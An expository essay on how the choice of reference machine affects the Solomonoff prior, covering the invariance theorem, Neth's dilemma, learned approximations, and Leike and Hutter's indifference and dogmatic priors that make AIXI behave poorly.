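But the argument doesn't depend on a contrived machine, such as one on which it takes very few bits to say that Bigfoot is next door. The Game of Life takes only a short program in ordinary programming languages, and Matolcsi's argument doesn't rely on any particular machine. Switching to another natural machine might only change which simulators have the most weight.

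## Choosing the machine that sets the weights

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so every weight in the Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of reference machine. The choice hardly matters for the total error over a long sequence, and defenders of the prior rely on this when they argue that different machines lead to nearly the same predictions in the long run. It offers much less reassurance about any single prediction.

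### The invariance theorem

Suppose U and V are universal machines. Because V can imitate any machine, there is a fixed string of bits z that makes V behave like U from then on. When V reads z followed by a program p, it prints whatever U would print for p:

V(zp) = U(p)

Theorists call z a compiler, though a programmer would probably call it an interpreter.

Now take the shortest program for some object x on U, which has K_U(x) bits. If we put z in front of it, we get a program that prints x on V. There may be a shorter program for x on V, but the shortest one can't be longer than this, so

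K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + length(z)

A compiler in the other direction gives the same inequality with U and V swapped. If c is the length of the longer compiler, the two complexities of x never differ by more than c. This result is called the invariance theorem, and c depends on the two machines but not on x. The same proof works for the complexity of a hypothesis.

The compiler also connects the two machines' predictions. Every program that prints x on U has a copy on V that is at most c bits longer, so the copy has at least 2^(−c) times the weight. Adding up all the programs gives

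M_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_U(x)

This is dominance applied to another machine's prior. A reasoner who uses either U or V therefore never falls more than c bits of log loss behind one who uses the other, however long the sequence.

### What 20 bits can change

Suppose both compilers are 20 bits long. A hypothesis can then be up to 20 bits shorter or longer on V than on U, so its weight can be up to 2^20 (about a million) times larger or smaller. If one hypothesis becomes 20 bits shorter and its rival becomes 20 bits longer, the ratio between their weights changes by a factor of 2^40 (about a trillion).

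A forecaster's loss seems tiny in comparison, since it is at most 20 bits over an infinite sequence. But a reasoner could lose those 20 bits gradually, by giving a probability of 1/2 to each of 20 events that the other reasoner was certain of. It could also lose them all at once, by giving a probability of one in a million to a single such event, and then match the other's predictions from then on.

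Even a very large constant may do little harm when data are plentiful. Yudkowsky's *Solomonoff induction: Intro Dialogue* treats the innate wiring of a baby's brain as a program of 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits, that contains a lot of useful information about the world. This program can outpredict a Solomonoff reasoner by at most 600 million bits in total. Each time the reasoner gives the next pixel half the probability that the baby gives it, one of those bits is used up. One character estimates that a person takes in about a million bits per second, so the total disadvantage is at most ten minutes' worth of data. The same argument applies to a programming language, with the length of its compiler in place of the 75 megabytes.

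This is a good argument about the total, but it limits the effect on particular hypotheses much less tightly. A compiler of only 1,000 bytes allows a weight to change by a factor of 2^8000, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

### When evidence settles the difference

The friend who takes Bigfoot seriously could defend himself by choosing a suitable machine. Suppose that on an ordinary machine, a program for our world with an empty room next door takes 750 bits, and a program for the same world with Bigfoot in that room takes 770. On the Bigfoot machine, the lengths are swapped. Two reasoners, one using each machine, listen at the door. An empty room is always silent, but if Bigfoot is there, each minute has a 50 per cent chance of being silent. For simplicity, we ignore all other hypotheses.

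| Silent minutes so far | Probability of Bigfoot, ordinary machine | Probability of Bigfoot, Bigfoot machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 99.9999% |
| 10 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1 in a trillion | 50% |
| 30 | 1 in 10^15 | 0.1% |
| 40 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in a million |

After 40 minutes, the reasoner with the Bigfoot machine is as sceptical as the other was at the start. It has lost about 20 bits, nearly all of them in the first 20 minutes, and will lose almost nothing more. Each silent minute halves both reasoners' odds, so the ratio between them stays at 2^40. But the ratio makes no practical difference once both probabilities are close to zero.

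Now suppose that Bigfoot is asleep and makes no sound, and the door is locked until Friday. Both hypotheses predict the same data until then, so listening doesn't change their weights. One reasoner remains almost certain that the room is empty and the other that it isn't, although they have the same evidence and both apply Bayes's rule correctly. They will keep disagreeing until someone opens the door, which may never happen.

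Neth (2022) gives a more general version of this problem in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Suppose a sequence begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones has to count and takes six. This difference in length seems to explain why we should expect another zero, but on a different universal machine, the program that switches to ones may be shorter.

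Neth calls such a machine "gruesome", after a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is green and we have already observed it, or if it is blue and we haven't. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but it is more complicated in a language that has a basic word for grue and none for green. Neth concludes that the Solomonoff prior gives us no reason to expect the next emerald to be green unless we have a reason to prefer the natural machine.

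An eleventh zero would refute the prediction of a switch after ten, but another machine could make a switch likely after eleven zeros, or after a million. Dominance limits how many such mistakes a reasoner can make with any one machine. A reasoner who gives a 1 a probability of 99 per cent and then sees a 0 loses 6.6 bits. If a 20-bit compiler lets the reasoner's machine run the programs of an ordinary one that predicts the zeros almost perfectly, the reasoner can make this mistake only about three times. With a 1,000-byte compiler, the limit is about 1,200 times. Dominance doesn't limit when these mistakes happen, so more can follow even a long record of success.

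### Convergence and its exceptions

If a computable source produces the data, predictors based on different machines eventually agree. Solomonoff's bound on the expected total squared error is about 0.35 for every bit of the source's shortest program. Switching to a machine that can run the first machine's programs through a 20-bit compiler raises the bound by at most 7. Because the bound is finite on either machine, both predictors approach the source's true probabilities, and therefore each other, with probability 1. Neth calls this the convergence reply to the charge that the prior is subjective.

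Neth also uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, which covers predictions about the whole future as well as the next bit. Suppose two predictors agree about which events have probability zero. As both observe the same data, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event goes to zero, except on a set of sequences to which both give probability zero. Neth applies the theorem to Solomonoff priors scaled so that their probabilities add up to 1, and uses dominance to argue that they meet its condition.

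Sterkenburg (2018) proves in *Universal Prediction* that these exceptions exist. For every universal machine, there is another universal machine and a sequence on which the two machines' predictors never converge. His proof uses a sequence that Hutter and Andrej Muchnik constructed in 2007 and that passes every computable test of randomness.

It may seem strange that two predictors can disagree forever when neither can fall more than c bits behind. But the losses can cancel out. Suppose one predictor gives 60 per cent to what happens next and the other gives 50 per cent. The first gains 0.26 bits. If they swap roles at the next step, the other predictor catches up, and this can continue indefinitely. The difference in their total losses never exceeds 0.26 bits, although their predictions always differ by 10 percentage points. (This only illustrates how the bound allows it. The actual sequence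 is much harder to construct.)

This exception is less serious than it sounds. Every computable source has zero probability of producing such a sequence, and Neth points out that all Bayesian convergence theorems have exceptions of this kind. But Sterkenburg notes that Carnap's predictors do better, since any two with finite λ converge on every sequence as the observed frequencies come to outweigh λ. In the earlier example with three colours of ball, λ = 3 and λ = 30 gave 85 and 50 per cent after ten black balls. After 1,000 black balls, they give 99.8 and 98.1 per cent.

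The size of the constant is a more serious problem. If we choose two machines first and then let the sequence grow, the difference between their complexities per bit goes to zero. With a constant of 20, it is at most 0.00002 per bit after a million bits. But if we choose the sequence first, we can find two machines whose complexities for it differ by as much as we like. A million random bits have a complexity of about a million on an ordinary machine, but only 1 on a machine that has those bits built in and prints them when its program starts with a 1.

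People who have to choose a prior have a finite record and want to know what comes next. For any finite record and any continuation, some universal machine makes that continuation highly probable. Convergence therefore doesn't tell them which machine to use now, though it helps people who have already settled on a few machines and can wait for more data.

The theorem also depends on how we define a hypothesis's weight. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* defines it as the probability that a random program begins with some code for the hypothesis, which counts every code and not just the shortest. No single constant limits how much these weights can change when the machine changes, although the mixture as a whole changes by at most a constant factor.

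### Neth's dilemma

Critics also object that nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior. Its defenders usually answer that we can treat it as an ideal and approximate it with the programs we find in a limited time. Neth argues that this answer undermines the convergence reply.

A predictor we can use has to be computable, and by Putnam's diagonal argument every computable predictor assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may assign probability zero to different sequences. They then disagree about which events have probability zero, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem no longer guarantees that they converge.

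For example, suppose a coin predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while a mixed predictor gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to a program that prints zeros forever. After ten zeros, the mixed predictor gives another zero a probability of 99.95 per cent, and the coin predictor still gives it 50 per cent. The difference is larger for the whole future. The mixed predictor gives a probability of 99.9 per cent that every later bit will be a zero, and the coin predictor gives this a probability of zero. As more zeros appear, this difference approaches 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

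The mixed predictor gave this outcome a probability of at least 1/2 from the start. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved a similar general result in 2018. If one predictor gives a positive probability to an event that another gives zero, the first must also give a positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they learn the same facts.

Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of the Solomonoff prior if we choose the machine to suit it. This includes the coin predictor, crude as it may seem. We can design a universal machine that runs only the coin predictor within the time limit and everything else later. Even if everyone used the same natural machine, they could search for programs in different ways and end up with different approximations.

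A defender of the Solomonoff prior might accept only approximations that assign probability zero to the same events. Neth answers that these approximations would then all rule out at least one computable sequence in advance. This would assume more about the world than that it is computable, and the Solomonoff prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

Another reply is that the approximations are only tools. A scientist's real probabilities would be the Solomonoff prior's, and the computer would help her estimate them, as a calculator helps someone estimate a square root. Neth grants that this would avoid the problem if anyone could have an uncomputable prior. But it seems likely that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one. If all the scientist's predictions and decisions came from the approximation, it is hard to see what would make the uncomputable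 prior hers.

The dilemma means that sensible approximations aren't guaranteed to agree, but it doesn't show that they will disagree in practice. If two approximations are both mixtures that include the true source, they both converge to its probabilities and so to each other. A lasting disagreement is possible only if at least one of them leaves the source out, perhaps because the source's program takes too long to run. This still weakens the defenders' position, because they now need an assumption about which programs might be producing the data. Neth adds that subjective Bayesians have little reason to worry, because they never expected people to agree without sharing some assumptions.

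### Learned approximations

Training a neural network is another way to approximate a mixture. Suppose we draw environments at random according to their weights, generate a sequence from each, and train a network to minimize log loss when predicting the sequences. The best predictor for this task is the universal mixture. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed training networks this way on the output of random programs.

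Real networks don't reach the minimum exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how much the remaining gap matters. They measure the gap by η, the network's excess log loss in bits over the exact mixture, averaged over sequences from that mixture. They also use the total squared error, which includes the errors for both possible values of each bit.

A small gap adds little error on average. If we draw the test environments with the same weights as the training environments, the gap adds at most 0.69 × η to the expected error. But in a single environment with weight w, the error can increase by an amount proportional to η/w. Suppose η is 0.01 bits and an environment has a weight of one in a million. The exact mixture's total error there is at most about 14, but the bound for the network is about 11,500.

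Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur. Their construction starts with a string of bits that is very improbable under the mixture but certain in one environment. Suppose the string's probability under the mixture is one in a million, and we change the predictor to treat the next 10,000 or so bits after it as coin tosses. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss, because the string almost never appears in training. But the string always appears in that one environment, where the change adds more than 5,000 to the error.

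An environment that is common on one machine may be rare on another, so the choice of machine matters here too. Li and Teng scale the weights to add up to 1. If c is the compiler constant, a weight can then change by a factor of up to 4^c. The environment's own length accounts for a factor of 2^c, and the total by which we divide the weights can account for another 2^c. Now train a network on environments drawn with one machine's weights and test it on environments drawn with another's. Compared with the exact mixture for the second machine, the network's extra error is on average at most

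0.69 × (√(2c) + √(4^c × η))²

The table gives this bound for a network with a gap of 0.01 bits and for a perfect predictor with no gap.

| Compiler constant c | Largest change in a weight | Extra error, no gap | Extra error, gap of 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 bit | 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 bits | 1,024 | 7 | 28 |
| 10 bits | about a million | 14 | 7,900 |
| 20 bits | about a trillion | 28 | 7.6 billion |

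After a change of machine, the bound is still finite and still doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. For an exact predictor, it grows in proportion to the compiler's length. For an approximate one, it grows exponentially with that length, and with a 20-bit compiler the gap η would have to be about 10^(−12) bits to keep the term 4^c × η near 1. These are upper limits, and a real network may do far better. But the usual reassurance that changing the machine adds "only a constant" applies mainly to the exact predictor, which nobody can build.

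A network trained on finite data may also give zero probability to an event that never appeared in its training sequences. If that event then occurs, the network's log loss is infinite. Li and Teng use squared error for this case because no single prediction can make it infinite.

Developers can limit the extra error on the tasks they care about by training on them more. If a tenth of the training sequences come from a chosen family of tasks and the gap is still 0.01 bits, the bound on the average extra error for that family is about 3, however rare those tasks were before. This works by putting the developers' knowledge of the tasks into the prior.

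### Is the prior a formal Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. The Solomonoff prior seems to turn it into mathematics, since each extra bit of program halves the weight. The invariance theorem partly supports this. If two machines have a compiler constant of 20 bits, a hypothesis that is more than 40 bits shorter than its rival on one machine is also shorter on the other. A few laws of physics are so much shorter than a list of every observation that they will be shorter on any two machines with reasonably short compilers. The order may change between machines for Bigfoot and the empty room, which differ by only 20 bits. If every universal machine is allowed, no margin is wide enough to guarantee the same order on all of them.

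Any prior over infinitely many programs favours short ones in a weaker sense. At most 1,000 programs can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, or the total would exceed 1. A similar limit applies to any other threshold, so all sufficiently long programs must have very little weight. But this doesn't help us choose between two particular hypotheses, because a prior could give more and more weight to longer programs up to a length of a billion bits and then start to decrease.

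Sterkenburg questions whether the Solomonoff prior has any special connection with simplicity. Suppose we generate programs with a biased coin that lands on 1 two thirds of the time. The program 11111 then has a probability of 32/243, or about 13 per cent, which is higher than the 1/27, or about 4 per cent, of the shorter program 000. Yet, under some technical conditions, the set of priors we get from all universal machines is the same for the biased coin as for a fair one. It is also exactly the set of mixtures with computable weights over all the hypotheses that Solomonoff and Levin admitted. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing a set of weights, which we could have written down without mentioning program length.

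The guarantees don't depend on simplicity either. They follow from dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis receive some positive weight. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that Occam's razor helps explain why the method predicts well. Every computable predictor, even a gruesome one, also favours simplicity in some language, because we can always design a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the predictor considers probable.

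*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* assumes that a random program generated our world, which would explain a preference for simplicity. But what counts as a random program depends on the machine, so the assumption doesn't determine which hypotheses are simple.

Some languages might still happen to suit our world well. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who chose the parameters of neural networks at random and examined which functions they computed. Functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly came up far more often than others. If real data have similar patterns, this may help explain why neural networks learn so well. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting, but he sees little use in treating this bias toward compressible functions as a stand-in for Solomonoff's universal one.

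For a long time, Solomonoff considered the prior's dependence on the choice of machine a serious flaw, and he looked for an objective machine that would remove it. He later accepted the choice as a necessary and subjective part of the method that lets people put what they already know into the prior.

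## Testing the prior in an agent that acts

A poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of bits to a forecaster's loss, but this guarantee doesn't extend to an agent whose actions affect what it observes. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that there is no invariance theorem for AIXI. They constructed two priors that make AIXI behave terribly. Both count as universal because they give every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight. Under the indifference prior, AIXI rates all policies equally. Under the dogmatic prior, it follows a policy chosen in advance, however bad, as long as that policy earns a little reward.

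### The indifference prior

The indifference prior comes from a reference machine that scrambles the agent's actions before any program receives them. Suppose the agent takes only one action, 0 or 1. On an ordinary machine, program p is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 0. Program q is 5 bits long and does the reverse. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so action 1 has four times the expected reward of action 0.

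The scrambling machine reads one extra bit at the front of every program. If this bit is 0, the machine runs the rest of the program as usual. If it is 1, the machine first flips the agent's action from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Each ordinary program now has two versions, both one bit longer and with half the original's weight.

| Program | Weight | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
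| 0p | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| 1p | 1/16 | 1 | 0 |
| 0q | 1/64 | 1 | 0 |
| 1q | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 5/64 | 5/64 |

The two actions now have equal value. This would happen with any set of ordinary programs, because every program that favours one action is paired with one of equal weight that favours the other.

If the agent lives for m steps, the machine reads m extra bits, one for each step. Suppose m is 2 and the agent plans to take action 0 and then action 1. The four patterns of flips turn this plan into 01, 00, 11 and 10, which are all the possible plans. They would do the same to any other plan, so the agent expects the same observations and rewards whatever it does. It can't learn its way out either, since each step has its own bit and the earlier ones reveal nothing about the next. (With more than two actions, the machine rotates them instead of flipping them.)

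AIXI's definition allows any choice when actions tie, so every policy is a correct AIXI policy for this prior, including one that always takes action 0.

This construction needs a finite lifetime, meaning that the discount factors are zero after step m. If the agent also cares about later rewards, its choices matter again from step m + 1, because the machine has no bits left to flip them with. A longer lifetime would require a different machine. Leike and Hutter consider the machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. They also point out that prediction has a similar problem. The number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence is at most about the length of its shortest program, so if that program is longer than m bits, the predictor may be wrong at each of the first m steps. The indifference prior therefore shows that long-run guarantees are of little use to agents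 or forecasters with short lifetimes, whereas the dogmatic prior can mislead an agent forever.

### Heaven and Hell

Stuart Armstrong illustrated the dogmatic prior with two environments in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 at every step. In Hell, a 0 earns a small reward ε, but once the agent has output a 1, it gets no reward from then on. In Heaven, a 0 also earns ε, and a 1 earns a reward of 1.

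Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent's prior gives Hell 95 per cent and Heaven 5 per cent. If we scale the discount factors to add up to 1, always outputting 0 is worth 0.1. Trying a 1 is worth 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the agent outputs a 0. Both environments give a reward of 0.1 for a 0, so receiving it doesn't change the agent's probabilities. If the agent is in Heaven, it misses nine tenths of the available reward forever. Armstrong noted that the agent gets stuck like this with any discounting if Hell has more than 1/ε times the weight of Heaven, here 10 times, and that we can make the ratio as large as we like by choosing a suitable machine.

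Dai objected that an agent built with this prior in our world would soon discover that it wasn't in Hell, because its reward for outputting 0 wouldn't always be exactly ε. Dai suggested a better example, an agent that keeps printing "I am stupid". Its prior gives a weight of ε to an ordinary universal prior and the rest to a more elaborate Hell. As long as the agent prints the sentence, this Hell produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities of the ordinary universal mixture. If the agent ever prints anything else, its reward is 0 forever. The agent can't rule out this Hell while it keeps printing the sentence, because this Hell predicts our world's responses as well as the ordinary mixture does. Armstrong replied that he had only wanted to show that an agent in Heaven would act as if it were in Hell, and he agreed that Dai's example was more general.

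Some participants in the discussion saw nothing wrong with this behaviour. If you don't know whether you are in Heaven or Hell, they argued, it may be too dangerous to find out. Armstrong agreed that an agent should follow its prior but, like Dai, he thought the prior was at fault. He said the choice of language had given Hell an artificially high probability.

### The theorem and its proof

Dai's example is very close to the construction in Leike and Hutter's proof. For any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε above 0, they construct another universal mixture ξ′. If the agent has followed π so far, and the expected value of continuing with π under ξ is above ε, then the next action of π is the only optimal one under ξ′, so an AIXI that uses ξ′ must take it. The prior ξ′ is called dogmatic by comparison with a person whose fear of hell keeps them faithful to a dogma.

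The proof starts by defining a punishing environment ν. While the agent's actions match π, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. Once an action differs from π's, every reward is 0. Because π is computable, a program can check whether the actions match, so ν belongs to the class of environments that AIXI considers.

The new mixture combines the two:

ξ′ = 1/2 × ν + ε/2 × ξ

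ξ′ is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps at least ε/2 times the positive weight it had in ξ, and the weights still add up to at most 1. With ε = 0.1, ν gets an additional weight of 0.5 and the whole ordinary mixture gets 0.05.

Now let the agent follow π for any number of steps. At each step, ν and ξ gave the same probability to what happened, so Bayes's rule multiplies both weights by the same number, and their shares stay where they began:

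share of ν = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91

share of ξ = 0.05 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09

The last step compares the agent's options. We scale values so that a reward of 1 at every remaining step is worth 1. If the agent continues with π, ν and ξ predict the same rewards, so π is worth as much under ξ′ as it was under ξ. If the agent deviates, ν predicts 0 forever and ξ can predict at most 1, so

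value of deviating ≤ 0.91 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091

In general, the limit is ε/(1 + ε), which is always less than ε. A policy worth more than ε therefore beats every alternative.

Suppose π is the policy of always pulling the left lever, which gives a reward of 0.2 each time, while the right lever would give 1. Once the agent has learned the left lever's reward, it values staying with that lever at about 0.2. Even if the ordinary mixture assigns probability close to 1 to the right lever giving 1, trying it is worth no more than 0.091. The agent therefore keeps pulling the left lever and gets a fifth of the reward it could have. If the right lever's expected reward under the ordinary mixture were only 0.5, trying it would be worth about 0.045, and the agent would keep pulling the left lever at even lower rewards.

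*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a version of the proof in which each environment has its own punishing copy, instead of one copy for the whole mixture. The copy behaves identically to the original as long as the agent follows π. The prior moves a share of 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its copy, so with ε = 0.1, deviating from π is worth at most 0.1. This version also works for classes of environments that don't contain their own mixture.

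### Why experience doesn't correct the belief

ξ′ is never much worse than ξ at forecasting. It gives every sequence at least 0.05 times the probability that ξ gives, so its total log loss is at most log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, higher, however long the sequence is and whatever actions produced it.

The false belief would also be easy to refute. If someone forced the agent to pull the right lever once and it received a reward of 1, ν's weight would drop to zero, because ν had assigned that reward probability zero. The remaining weights would be those of the ordinary mixture, updated on everything the agent had seen. The agent would incur a few bits of prediction loss, and ν would never again deter it from pulling the right lever.

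But the agent never makes that test. While it follows π, its predictions are exactly those of an agent with the ordinary prior, so it doesn't lose the 4.3 bits. Someone who checked its forecasts against what happened would find nothing wrong, because its only mistake is about what would happen if it deviated from π.

The figure of 0.091 already includes the benefit of exploring, because the calculation has the agent find the better lever on its first try and use it forever. The agent would gain a lot from the experiment if it survived, but it believes there is a 91 per cent chance that it will lose all future reward.

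One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's example compared the agent to a society that sacrifices people so that the sun will rise. The sun has risen after every sacrifice, and nobody dares to skip one. That society could at least study the sun in other ways, but as long as AIXI obeys, everything it can observe is the same in the punishing environment as in the ordinary mixture.

*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a program for demonstrating agents of this kind, includes a small experiment with a dogmatic prior. The agent is in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where a dispenser gives a reward of 100 three quarters of the time. Its prior assigns a high probability, but less than 1, to the surrounding squares being traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It loses only 1 point per step by staying in its corner. The maze has no traps, but the agent stays in the corner for the whole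 simulation and never earns a positive reward. The experiment uses a short list of possible mazes instead of all programs, so the problem isn't limited to universal priors or to agents that nobody can build.

### How far the result reaches

The policy π has to be computable, because otherwise no program in the class could check whether the agent was following it. This restriction is weak, since it allows any policy that can be written as a program, including doing nothing. It disappears for an agent with a finite lifetime, because only finitely many histories can occur in m steps and a program can store the policy's action for each of them in a table. Leike and Hutter conclude that for any policy of such an agent, there is a universal prior under which only that policy is optimal, at least for histories in which the agent has followed it. The indifference prior, by contrast, makes all policies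 optimal at once.

The other condition is that the expected value of π stays above ε. If π turns out to earn almost nothing, the agent has little to lose and may risk the punishment. Dai pointed out that someone could therefore get his agent to stop printing "I am stupid" by giving it no reward for long enough. But if ε is very small, such as one in a million, an occasional reward caused by a cosmic ray hitting the hardware might be enough to keep the agent following π.

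A designer of bad priors can also choose ε small enough that AIXI follows π until the remaining rewards barely affect the total. Suppose the discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so that rewards after the tenth step make up 1/1,024 of the total. There are finitely many possible histories of up to ten steps, and the ordinary mixture gives π a positive expected value after each of them, because some program gives a reward of 1 whatever happens. If ε is below the smallest of these values, AIXI follows π for all ten steps, even if π receives no reward. Its total value then differs from that of π by at most 1/1,024. Leike and Hutter prove that this method can bring AIXI's value as close as we like to that of any computable policy, in any environment, including uncomputable ones.

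They also ask whether AIXI succeeds at simpler tasks. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between several levers with fixed chances of giving a reward, a dogmatic prior can keep it on any lever with a positive expected reward. In a Markov decision process, where the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the prior can keep the agent in any loop that gives some reward. A delivery robot might circle between two rooms forever because it gets a small reward on each round.

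Sequence prediction is the most surprising case because it is what Solomonoff's method does best. Suppose the agent guesses each bit of a sequence, earning a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let π be a policy that guesses every third bit correctly and the rest incorrectly. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π earns an average reward of 1/3, less than the 1/2 it would get by guessing at random. It may give the wrong answer even when it can predict the next bit correctly. With discount factors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, π is worth 1/7, or about 0.14, just before two wrong guesses, which is still more than the 0.091 that deviating could be worth.

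AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter point out that the threat of hell doesn't deter such an agent, because it ignores later rewards. When π is about to guess wrong, the agent expects to earn almost nothing by obeying, so it tries the other answer, receives a reward of 1, and learns that the punishment isn't real. This works only if wrong guesses earn no reward. If the left lever gives a reward of 0.2 every time, ν predicts an immediate reward of 0 for pulling the right one, so even an agent that cares only about the next reward will stay on the left.

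A more general exception concerns ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. The agent's effective horizon, the number of future steps that account for most of the remaining value, must also grow without limit. For example, with discount factors of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the 1,000 steps after step 1,000 carry about as much total weight as all the steps after them. As the horizon grows, the value lost by exploring for a fixed number of steps shrinks relative to what the agent could gain. Hutter had proved that under these conditions a Bayesian agent's value approaches the best possible value, whatever positive weights it starts with.

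This exception doesn't help AIXI as usually defined. Leike stresses that the agent's prior must cover only ergodic processes, which rules out any environment where a mistake can do permanent harm. AIXI's prior covers all programs, including those that generate such environments, so a dogmatic AIXI could get stuck even if the real environment is ergodic. The designer would have to know in advance that every mistake is recoverable and exclude all other hypotheses, which conflicts with the aim of a prior for a reasoner who knows nothing yet.

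The same problem affects agents that treat themselves as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and that may live among other agents of the same kind. It proves that for any such environment and any set of deterministic policies, the agents can have beliefs that make each agent's policy its best choice and that are never contradicted by what it observes. For example, two traders could refuse each other's offers forever because each is convinced that accepting one would be ruinous. The paper adds that predicting your own actions may make the problem worse. An ordinary agent fears that deviating from its policy will cause a disaster, but an agent that predicts its own actions may also take the deviation itself as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

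### How unusual the bad machines are

We might hope to exclude bad priors by allowing only reference machines that are close to an ordinary one, meaning that each machine can run the other's programs through a short compiler. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the lengths of these compilers. The table's middle column omits a fixed number of bits. K measures complexity on the ordinary machine U, so K(U) is the length of U's shortest description of itself.

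| Prior | Running the bad machine on U | Running U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) | m |
| Dogmatic, policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) | −log₂(ε), rounded up |

For the indifference prior, the compiler in the last column grows with the agent's lifetime. For an agent that acts a million times, the prior would require a machine whose compiler to the ordinary one is a million bits long, and a limit on compiler length would exclude that machine.

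The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. A policy such as "always pull the left lever" has a very short program, so the middle column is small. The last column grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε:

| ε | Share of the punishing environment | Most that deviating can be worth | Limit on extra log loss | Compiler for U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.091 | 4.3 bits | 4 bits |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.0099 | 7.6 bits | 7 bits |
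| 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 20.9 bits | 20 bits |

A 20-bit compiler is tiny compared with those for real programming languages. A forecaster would lose at most about 21 bits because of it, but it can keep an agent on a policy that earns two millionths of the possible reward. A limit on compiler length strict enough to prevent this would exclude nearly every language that people use. Leike and Hutter add that such a limit would only move the problem, since someone has to choose the ordinary machine from which compiler length is measured.

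Leike found a third bad prior for which one of the compilers has no length. It affects AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length, which Hutter designed to run on a real computer. AIXItl searches for proofs that a program never overestimates the expected reward of its own policy. At each step, it runs all the programs for which it has found a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate.

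Leike's machine does what the ordinary machine does, but also searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. If it found one, it would report a value of 2, which is impossibly high. Assuming the axioms are consistent, it never will, so the two machines give the same output for every program. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. AIXItl therefore can't prove that the search will never succeed, and without that proof it can't verify any program, so its list stays empty and it never acts. Leike calls this the Gödel prior. It assigns the same weights as the ordinary prior, so the problem comes from how AIXItl reasons about the machine. Other ways of approximating AIXI avoid it.

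None of these results shows that an ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic prior. Participants in the discussion of Armstrong's example guessed that a language such as C++ would be safe and that the problem would arise only with a language designed to cause it. Armstrong shared this intuition but said it wasn't a proof. There is some reason to think the intuition is right about the punishing environment ν. A small change to ν's program produces an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after a deviation instead of 0, and on an ordinary machine the two programs should be about the same length. The possible punishment and the possible reward would then roughly cancel out, whereas the dogmatic prior adds weight only to the punishment.

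But an agent can get stuck even if nobody designs a punishment for it. In the earlier example with two levers, the agent missed half of its reward because the program for a worthless right lever was 2 bits shorter than the program for a good one. Any ordinary language could contain a 2-bit difference like this. That agent was acting optimally under its own prior, and so is a dogmatic AIXI. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI's optimality as an average over environments, weighted by the prior. No other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior, although another may do much better in a particular environment. If the prior gives a punishing environment 91 per cent of the weight, avoiding its punishment is the best any agent can do on average.

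## Finding a standard by which to call a prior bad

A dogmatic AIXI is optimal under its own prior, so we need another measure to say that it does badly. An obvious candidate is its average reward across many environments.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they wanted a definition that was formal, objective and usable as a test. In the version that Leike and Hutter use, the intelligence of a policy π under a universal prior w is

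Υ(π) = the sum over all ν of w(ν) × V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π in environment ν, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. This sum is the policy's expected reward under the universal mixture, which is exactly what AIXI maximises. An AIXI that uses the same prior therefore gets the highest score by definition.

No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class includes a heaven environment that always gives a reward of 1 and a hell environment that always gives 0, whatever the agent does. AIXI's opposite, an agent that minimises expected reward, gets the lowest score. Scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other.

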